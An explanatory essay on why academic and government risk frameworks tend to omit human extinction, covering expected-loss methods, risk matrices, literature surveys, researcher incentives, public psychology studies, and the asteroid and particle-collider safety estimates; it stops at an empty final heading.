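# Why academic risk frameworks tend to leave out existential risk, and how later work has responded

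## What a risk framework needs, and why extinction fits it badly

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an irreversible loss of comparable size such as a permanent global collapse. The causes researchers discuss most are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change, advanced artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Engineers, disaster agencies and governments use risk frameworks, which are sets of definitions, rules and methods for deciding which dangers to assess and how to compare them. Most of these frameworks developed around floods, fires, accidents and epidemics, which recur, can be counted, and leave survivors who can learn from them. Extinction has none of these features, and the frameworks have mostly left it out. Since the early 2000s, a small research field called existential risk studies has examined extinction directly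 and urged the older disciplines to include it.

### How standard risk analysis works

Risk analysis usually starts with three questions from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They asked what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the full list of answers, with each entry giving a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. Their examples came largely from nuclear safety. Analysts still work this way, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites them for pairing probabilities with consequences.

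To compare one list with another, analysts often boil each down to a single figure, the expected loss. They multiply the probability of each scenario by its damage and add up the results:

$$E(d) = \sum_i p_i \cdot d_i$$

Suppose a town lies behind a dike on a river. About once in ten years the drains back up and cause £2 million of damage. About once in a thousand years the dike breaks and the flood causes £200 million of damage. The expected loss from the drains is 0.1 × £2 million, or £200,000 a year. The expected loss from a dike break is 0.001 × £200 million, also £200,000 a year. The total is £400,000 a year, and the council can compare this with the price of pumps or a higher dike.

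The sum is convenient, but it hides how severe each loss is. Wet cellars every decade and a ruined town every thousand years get the same total, though the town will recover easily from the first and may never recover from the second. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

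Disaster agencies divide the same problem differently, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as the process that may cause harm, exposure as the people and property in its way, and vulnerability as whatever makes them easy to harm. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* expresses this division as probabilities, multiplying the chance of high water by the chance that the dike fails given high water, and by the chance of a certain number of deaths given both.

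Suppose the town's river reaches a dangerous level one year in a hundred, and the dike fails in one of every ten such years. The dike protects 4,000 people, one in a hundred of whom would drown if it failed. That gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 4,000 × 0.01, or 0.04 expected deaths a year. A siren that cuts the death rate to one in four hundred lowers the figure to 0.01 without any change in the river. The main advantage of the split is that it shows where people can act even when they can't control the hazard.

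Many organisations have neither the data nor the time for such calculations and use a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), which covers one English county, has five likelihood columns, running from under 0.2% to over 25%. The British government also scores likelihood from 1 to 5, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* lists seven dimensions of impact, including human welfare. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5% to 25%. The grid is a tool for sorting risks, and the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it for deciding which issues need treatment first.

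### What counts as existential, and what as catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition includes futures in which many people are still alive, and scholars have argued ever since over what "potential" means.

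Others have preferred something narrower. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) focuses as far as possible on what could kill everyone and how likely it is. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. That is close to the most useful definition for judging risk frameworks, because people can use it without first agreeing on what humanity ought to become.

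Global catastrophic risk is the wider category and covers disasters on a world scale from which recovery may be possible. Researchers usually define it by a numerical threshold, which has changed over time. Sundaram and Mani trace it from an early suggestion of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses to the 10% of world population that Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) adopted in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) raised the threshold to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and kept 10% for "global decimation". They reasoned that humanity has lost a tenth of its population before but never a quarter, though they conceded that the thresholds are "partly arbitrary".

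The choice of threshold still matters. With about 8 billion people alive, 10% means 800 million deaths and 25% means 2 billion. Sundaram and Mani give figures of between 7 million and 20 million deaths for Covid-19, which would pass the oldest threshold on the higher estimate but fall far short of the later two on any estimate.

### Four things a framework asks of a danger

To apply a risk framework to a danger, assessors need a record of past events, a bounded scope, a finite value for the loss, and someone responsible for acting. They have all four for a river flood, but each is hard to establish for extinction.

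Assessors normally estimate a hazard's frequency from the record of past events. *Disaster risk assessment* (2017), the standard definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, includes reviewing a hazard's location, intensity, frequency and probability. Human extinction has never happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to record it. Bostrom concluded that societies therefore can't learn to manage it by trial and error, as they did with most other dangers.

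The theory of risk analysis allows for events without data, so it isn't to blame for this gap. Kaplan and Garrick held that probability is a degree of belief and frequency a count of repeated trials, and that analysts who lack data must use probability. They also proposed adding a line to the list for scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and treating the fact that none has occurred so far as evidence of how likely one is. But such evidence can't settle much. The world has gone about eighty years with nuclear weapons and without extinction. If the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, the world would still survive that long about 45% of the time; at 1 in 1,000, it would do so 92% of the time. The record barely distinguishes the two rates, yet the first would make extinction within a century more likely than not.

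Scope is a simpler obstacle. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines its subject as potential loss to "a system, society or a community in a specific period of time", and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* covers risks that may directly affect the United Kingdom and its interests. Extinction would affect every society at once, and all later periods. A national assessor who does include it will count only the national share of the loss, and cannot assume, as disaster plans do, that an undamaged neighbour will be able to help.

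The formula needs a figure for $d$, the value of the loss. If an analyst counts only people now alive, a danger with a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. But extinction also removes everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom noted that this multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on whether and how much one discounts future benefits. Depending on that choice, the same danger may rank beside road accidents or above every other risk on the list. If the analyst treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and the formula can no longer rank such dangers against one another.

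A risk framework needs someone to be responsible for the risk. Engineers rarely have to think about this requirement, because a dike has an owner. The UK Government (2025) divides the work on the catastrophic risks in its national plans between the Cabinet Office and a lead department. For global catastrophes, however, Sundaram and Mani found it almost impossible to say with certainty who the duty-bearers would be. Bostrom's economic explanation was that lower existential risk is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it has paid, so each has a reason to let others pay.

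### Deep uncertainty and fat tails

Kaplan and Garrick believed that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability, but experts who read the same literature on existential risk arrive at different ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one published judgement that extinction from an engineered pathogen is possible but extremely unlikely, and another, from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the probability is as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

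Deep uncertainty means that analysts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model, or the range of outcomes. Kemp and colleagues place climate damages in this category and argue that deep uncertainty should prompt precaution. One tool they mention is the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes and so needs no probabilities. It works for choosing between dikes but is less useful for extinction. If every available policy leaves some chance of extinction, they all have the same worst outcome, so the criterion cannot rank them.

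A fat tail is a different problem, and it can arise even when the probabilities are known. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are much more likely than a normal curve implies. On a normal curve, an outcome four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one at two, and an outcome at eight is about 50 billion times rarer than one at four. In a fat tail, probabilities fall far more slowly. In one common form, each doubling in size makes an event four times rarer, however large the event already is.

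This can make an estimate of expected loss based on past averages badly wrong. If a type of disaster becomes ten times rarer with every tenfold rise in deaths, events that kill between 100 and 1,000 people contribute exactly as much to the expected loss as events that kill between 100 million and 1 billion. But the last few decades of data would include many of the smaller events and none of the larger ones. If a tenfold rise in deaths makes the disaster only five times rarer, the largest events contribute 64 times as much as the small ones, and nearly all the risk comes from events of a size absent from the data.

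### Judged negligible, or impossible to represent

A danger may be missing from a framework because assessors judged its probability to be close to zero and dropped it, or because the method has no place for it. In the second case, assessors may never have judged how likely it is.

British practice has an explicit rule of the first kind. A government document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published shows that officials could set a scenario aside if they gave it less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years. A cut-off on probability alone works only if the scenarios it excludes would cause losses of ordinary size. A danger with a steady annual probability just under this threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring over a century, and if it would kill everyone alive, its expected loss is close to 80,000 deaths a year.

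Researchers who study extinction draw such lines too. Bostrom left supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and biodiversity loss off his list of ways the world might end suddenly, because they seemed too unlikely to cause a terminal global disaster. Others can dispute such judgements with evidence, and on volcanoes they have. Sundaram and Mani cite an argument, co-authored by Mani, that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century is as high as 1 in 6, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an eruption at 1 in 10,000. Those outcomes are not quite the same, but the dispute is still about a probability.

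The likelihood-impact matrix fails in the second way. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reported that the top impact rating in Britain's risk register was for events causing more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. A disaster that kills 1,100 people therefore gets the same impact score as one that kills 8 billion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, they share a cell, although the expected deaths are about one and 8 million. Research into the likelihood of extinction would not fix this, because the two impact scores would still be the same.

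That suggests a rough test for why an assessment omits a particular danger: suppose the danger's estimated probability rose a thousandfold. If the assessment would then include it at roughly its proper weight, the assessors had judged it negligible, and the remedy is a better estimate. If the assessment would still omit it, or put it in the same category as far smaller disasters, the method cannot represent it, and the scale, scope or valuation has to change. Published risk registers seldom show which explanation applies. They list the dangers they include, so readers can easily mistake a gap in the method for a finding that the danger is small.

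## Academic publishing: how little was written and why researchers stayed away

The officials and engineers who write risk frameworks rely on published research, and until recently very little of it was about human extinction. The best-known evidence is a comparison Bostrom published in 2013. He searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". He thought it striking how little attention scholars gave human extinction compared with less important subjects.

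Schuster and Woods (2021), two humanities scholars critical of Bostrom, repeated his search in March 2020 for *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They found 2,103 papers on dung beetles in Scopus and 100 on "human extinction", a ratio of 21 to 1, compared with at least 18 to 1 in Bostrom's search. But they also found 7,166 papers on genocide and reported a huge amount of research on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. They thought Bostrom had found so little because his search terms were too narrow.

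A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, compared Google Scholar results for the two topics in February 2019, counting only work since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940. Extinction had more results than dung beetles once the search also included asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts and excluded citation-only entries, but a sample showed that many of those results were irrelevant.

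Keyword counts capture some of these topics better than others. Nearly every paper on dung beetles contains the words "dung beetle", but a paper on crop failure after a nuclear war may never mention human extinction. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a great deal of research bears on particular existential risks. His count is good evidence for the narrower claim that hardly anyone was writing about extinction in general, including how likely it is from all causes together, how the dangers compare, and what they have in common.

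### A map of the literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made a much more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They measured how similar the documents were by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it, so that a few famous works would not make unrelated documents look similar. Software grouped the documents into clusters, and the researchers voted to remove clusters on other subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient.

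The remaining 1,105 documents fall into ten clusters. Five cover artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, governance, and emerging biotechnologies. The others cover the field's founding texts, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of the documents mention the terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers screened by hand shows the same trend.

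The field still has no journal of its own. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers, but each covers only one or two of the clusters. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of publications, and many of the most prolific ones work at a few specialist institutes, the oldest founded in 2005.

Nuclear war has no cluster, although scholars have studied it for decades. Jehn and colleagues think this is because its researchers had formed their own field long before the new terms appeared, and most of their work shares few references with the newer literature. They suspect something similar of ecological collapse, which is also largely missing. One of their examples is a study Jehn led on seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war, which falls outside their survey because it uses neither search term. The missing cluster is therefore evidence of a gap between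 two groups of researchers, but a poor measure of how much work on nuclear war exists.

Sundaram and Mani ran a simpler search of the literature up to 2024. They found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in the Scopus database, and 244 and 76 in Web of Science. They called the analysis crude. It missed the reports, shared documents and forum posts in which much of the field's work appears, and the terms also appear in irrelevant papers, such as those on "existential risks" to an industry.

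The OpenAlex total is more than ten times the Web of Science total, probably in large part because the OpenAlex search also covered full texts. The absolute number of papers is therefore not very informative. The growth is more believable, because Sundaram and Mani also found a steep rise from around 2010. They put the share from the United States and Britain at 64.8% and the share from Africa at 1.1%. However, both surveys searched for English phrases, which probably exaggerates the dominance of English-speaking countries.

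### Careers, funding and questions no experiment can settle

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie explains in detail why researchers might avoid existential risk. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which scientists work methodically through ideas close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He argues that studying extinction requires hot searches, because the events have no precedent, the systems are too tangled to study one part at a time, and nobody knows all the possible causes.

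Currie thinks modern science mostly rewards cold searches. Funders want explicit goals and likely results, so it is hard to get funding for open-ended exploration. Reviewers prefer questions that their own discipline already considers legitimate, and interdisciplinary work tends to end up in less prestigious journals. The head of a large laboratory who takes on a strange project also risks the careers of junior staff, which are already precarious. Currie cites a 2017 *Nature* editorial on a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists. Three-quarters of them intended to stay in science, but the editorial noted that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post.

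Currie calls a science "well adapted" when its incentives encourage the results people want from it, given how hard those results are to get. He points to possible models for extinction research, such as grants for exploratory work and journals that publish any methodologically sound result.

The link between the measured job figures and extinction research is an argument, and Currie calls his own list of causes "undoubtedly speculative". Testimony from working scientists gives this argument some support. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom reports that researchers who avoid high-risk work blame the funding agencies, though he adds that everyone thinks someone else is at fault. Hyams (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, drew on in-depth interviews with leading AI and biotechnology researchers, and one theme was how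 career incentives shape research. However, the interviewees work on technologies that might cause a catastrophe, so their answers are only indirect evidence of why so few scholars study catastrophes.

Output has risen about fifteenfold since 2010, even though peer review, crowded job markets and disciplinary journals all remained in place. Over the same period, new institutes began employing people to work on the subject. This is rough evidence that a lack of money and jobs had held research back, although popular books and progress in AI could also have drawn people in.

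Researchers may also have stayed away because claims about extinction are hard to check. As *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* points out, a student who wants to study beetles can buy some traps and follow a professor to a national park, while one interested in extinction will find few classes, lists of open questions or reliable methods.

Lack of experiments can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in other sciences work without them. Currie points to palaeontologists and geologists, who can't rerun the past but build speculative scenarios, draw testable hypotheses from them, and borrow whatever methods help. The comparison is limited, because palaeontologists have fossils to study and there is no such evidence of a future pandemic. But researchers can still test single steps in a scenario, such as whether seaweed would grow after a nuclear war. Papers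 on single steps are also the least likely to mention extinction, so keyword counts may miss the most testable work on the subject.

### The fear of seeming alarmist

Some researchers may have stayed away to protect their reputations. Currie borrows the philosopher Huw Price's idea of a "reputation trap", in which even casual, open-minded interest in a radical idea can damage a respected scientist's reputation. Extinction is an obvious candidate for such a trap, since most people know it from films. Scientists who warn about a technology in their own field take a further risk, because a technology that begins to look illegitimate can quickly lose new researchers and funding.

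Such warnings will also usually look mistaken, even when they are correct. If a danger has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, there is a 99% chance that it won't. Currie worries that a run of apparent failures would reduce public trust in the field, and that a warning people took too seriously could lead to rash policy. He has no figures on how many researchers these worries have put off. Complaints of excessive caution are also common in climate science.

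*Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes a principle to counter scientists' fear of raising false alarms: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. This follows from the formula for expected loss. The essay attributes the fear partly to the lack of a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", which scientists and journalists can use to hold one another to account. However, a lower bar will also let in more false alarms.

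### How people judge extinction

Several writers have looked for the cause in human psychology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied research on errors of judgement to global risks, including availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He cited a study in which people's mistakes about causes of death correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with how selectively two newspapers reported them. He also cited work showing that people on flood plains turned down heavily subsidised insurance, and that managers there seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so by the same logic we would expect people to badly underrate the risk.

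The errors about floods and causes of death are well measured, but extending them to extinction is an inference. There is less evidence for Yudkowsky's most striking claim, that extinction seems to trigger a separate way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He presented this as a personal observation, and Vision of Earth's *Know yourself*, a blog post that quotes him, adds only that its writers had met the same attitude.

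The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offered a broader theory. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, set rare catastrophes against the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each have a reason to overuse something they share, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that kind of tragedy but not, as Bostrom had already argued, to prevent extinction. He described three mechanisms:

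- Unavailability is the same problem that Yudkowsky described: people pay little attention to risks they have never experienced.
- Mass numbing means that an enormous number of deaths can move people less than the story of one.
- Under-deterrence means that the threat of punishment has little force if the disaster would also destroy the courts.

The third explanation is a point of logic and needs no experiment to support it. The first two are claims about psychology, and they may explain the public's indifference better than they explain academics' silence. Wiener argued that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about risks people have experienced. He thought the best argument for precaution was that people can't learn from experience with such catastrophes, but he warned that careless precautions could create catastrophic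 risks of their own.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge human extinction. In their first survey, of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad. Asked how strongly humanity needs to prevent it, respondents answered 6 out of 7 on average. Most respondents therefore did not share the attitude Yudkowsky described.

The main experiments adapted a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, because 80% is more than 20%, while someone who cares mainly about the loss of all future generations should choose the second.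 Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They asked 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students the question, and gave some of them altered versions. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterilisation. A third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and the last described a very long and much better future for survivors. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

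| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many participants hadn't thought about the long term until someone mentioned it. The zebra result suggests that sympathy for the human victims had drawn participants' attention to the immediate deaths. The American result for sterilisation was not statistically significant.

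Whether the original answers reveal a bias depends on one's ethics. A participant who thinks that only people now alive matter makes no mistake in choosing the first difference. The participants were members of the public and students, so the study can't show why academics chose other topics. If academics think the same way, they might see extinction as the largest kind of ordinary disaster and see no need for a separate literature on it.

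More recent experiments count against the idea that people can't imagine extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. These estimates are loose because many people struggle with probabilities, but they are far from zero. The same people said the chance would have to reach 30% in the United States and 40% in China before prevention became society's top priority. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

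Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. In another experiment, participants took a 10 to 15 minute course on calculating expected losses. That did not change their priorities either, so not knowing how to do the calculation is unlikely to be the main reason the public ranks extinction so low.

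## Asteroids and particle colliders: estimating a probability without a precedent

Scientists have long studied asteroid impact, one possible cause of extinction, with the ordinary methods of hazard research. Geologists can count and date the craters left by past impacts, and astronomers can find asteroids still in orbit. Researchers use these records to draw a size-frequency curve, which shows how often an object of at least a given width strikes the Earth. Kaplan and Garrick recommended a curve of the same form for comparing risks, with damage in place of width. The risk from particle colliders is much harder to estimate. In 1999 and again in 2008, some people feared that a new machine might destroy the planet, and there was no record of accidents from which to estimate the danger.

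### From craters to a yearly probability

Suppose geologists study a region that covers 1% of the Earth's surface and has kept its craters for 500 million years. They find five craters so large that only asteroids more than 1 km wide could have made them. The region has averaged one such impact every 100 million years, so the whole Earth should have one about every million years, and the chance in any year is about 1 in a million. Astronomers can check this estimate by counting asteroids. If 1,000 asteroids of that size pass near the Earth, and each has on average a 1 in a billion chance of hitting it in a given year, the total chance is again 1 in a million.

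*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for an asteroid 10 km wide, which could plausibly kill everyone. *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), quotes about 1 in a billion for large impacts but doesn't give a width.

The long-run average rate of asteroid impacts is a poor forecast once astronomers know where the asteroids are. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but 1 in 120,000 for the next one, because surveys had found about 95% of these asteroids and none of them was on course to hit the Earth.

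What an impact would do to people is much more uncertain. Seth Baum surveyed research on asteroid risk in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018) and found that it dealt mainly with physical and environmental effects. For the human effects, analysts often assumed that any impact above a certain size would cause a global catastrophe. Baum considered that threshold deeply uncertain. It depends on how far dust would cut harvests, how much food people had stored, and whether countries kept trading. He also pointed out that most studies ignored the possibility of a government mistaking the explosion for a nuclear attack.

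The estimated frequency of a global catastrophe depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Ord put the chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than 10 km at 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, so on his figures impacts become about five times rarer with each doubling in width. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 1 km and 4 km, the estimate could vary by a factor of nearly 30, even among people who accept the same impact rates.

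### Cosmic rays as a safety record

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Shortly before it started up, the press reported fears that it might end the world. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to look into them, and Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three scenarios:

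- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it.
- It might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread through the universe at the speed of light.
- It might produce a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them, and perhaps grow until it had consumed the Earth.

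They dismissed the black hole by calculation, because even on generous assumptions gravity in the collisions would be about $10^{22}$ times too weak. For the other two they also had a kind of safety record. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. For strangelets, the argument from the Moon goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and the lunar surface contains iron and has no atmosphere to shield it. At the energies of earlier accelerators, about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there.
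2. Most strangelets would have broken up in the lunar soil. If one in a million survived, that still leaves the equivalent of $10^{22}$ useful trials.
3. The Moon has not turned into strange matter. The chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in $10^{22}$.
4. RHIC would make about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions in ten years. Multiplying the two figures gives a limit of $2 \times 10^{-11}$, or 1 in 50 billion, on the chance of a disaster.

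The result depends heavily on how closely the natural collisions have to resemble the artificial ones. Jaffe and colleagues calculated four versions of it. In the table, "gold" covers all nuclei of roughly that weight, which are rare in cosmic rays.

| Collisions on the Moon | Equivalent number of trials | Upper limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | $10^{22}$ | 1 in 50 billion |
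| Gold on iron, lower energy | $10^{17}$ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | No limit |

They took the top row most seriously because they thought strangelets, if they exist, would form more easily at lower energies. But that judgement relies on theory, and the cosmic-ray argument was attractive partly because it seemed not to need theory.

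Speed also weakened the comparison with the Moon. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon drives the debris forward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably shatter. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) assumed, as a worst case, that collisions produce only strangelets that move slowly relative to the collision's centre of mass. On that assumption, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit on the risk.

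Dar and colleagues looked instead at the rare cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space. If those collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would drift in the gas from which stars form and later convert the stars into strange matter, in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this rate, the group calculated that the chance of producing a slow strangelet must be below 1 in $10^{19}$ per collision, which puts the chance over ten years of running RHIC below $2 \times 10^{-8}$, or 1 in 50 million.

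This limit has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star, but at RHIC it would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) discussed how these limits could fail, but stressed that this did not affect the theoretical case for safety. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and ultimately relied on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, last long enough in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge, and form in a collision far too hot for it, and they considered each of these unlikely.

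### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, reaches much higher energies. CERN commissioned a first safety report, and the result, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found no basis for any conceivable threat. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed this shortly before the machine started.

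Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About $10^{17}$ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone, and about $10^{31}$ across the visible universe. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* gives about a million for the Earth, but the tenfold difference hardly affects the argument.

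Black holes needed more attention this time, because some theories with extra dimensions of space allow tiny ones to form at the LHC. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had directly observed that process. The problem with speed also returned, since a stable, uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with several layers of argument:

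- Basic quantum principles imply that such a black hole would decay in around $10^{-27}$ seconds.
- If it didn't decay, it would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and both are still here.
- If it were somehow both stable and uncharged, its growth would depend on the distance at which gravity starts to behave normally. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow dangerous. Above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

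The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. This argument is much stronger than one based only on the Earth's survival, because dense stars can stop black holes that would pass through the Earth.

The LHC safety analysis does not automatically apply to a more powerful collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, because the relevant astrophysics changes considerably at higher energies. They could exclude stable charged black holes, but they had to work out new limits from dense stars for uncharged ones.

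### How small is small enough?

Kent objected that physicists had described these limits as reassuring without comparing them with the size of the loss. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, Dar and colleagues' limit of 1 in 50 million was compatible with up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest numerical limit in the RHIC review with up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the world's population is the standard formula for expected loss, but Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd".

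Some of the physicists had also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit allows for an average of one dangerous strangelet over that time, so, as Kent pointed out, it is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. The first version of the RHIC review described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such comments after Kent criticised them, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

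Kent looked for a standard in the rules for nuclear waste. Britain's radiation protection board expected operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a limit of about $10^{-15}$ a year. The limit from Dar and colleagues works out at $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year, 2 million times higher. Counting future generations, assuming humanity might otherwise last a billion years, would tighten the standard to $10^{-22}$.

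A rival proposal was the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that one danger does not excuse another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by noting that far more people die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so they are not an unavoidable background risk.

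The objection also has limits. An upper limit can be higher than the true risk, which Kent accepted may well be zero. He left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough on their own, and agreed that the benefits of research might justify some risk, a trade-off that the judge Richard Posner later tried to price. But someone who defends an experiment by its benefits has to argue that the risk is worth taking, which is a different claim from calling it negligible.

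### The chance that the argument is wrong

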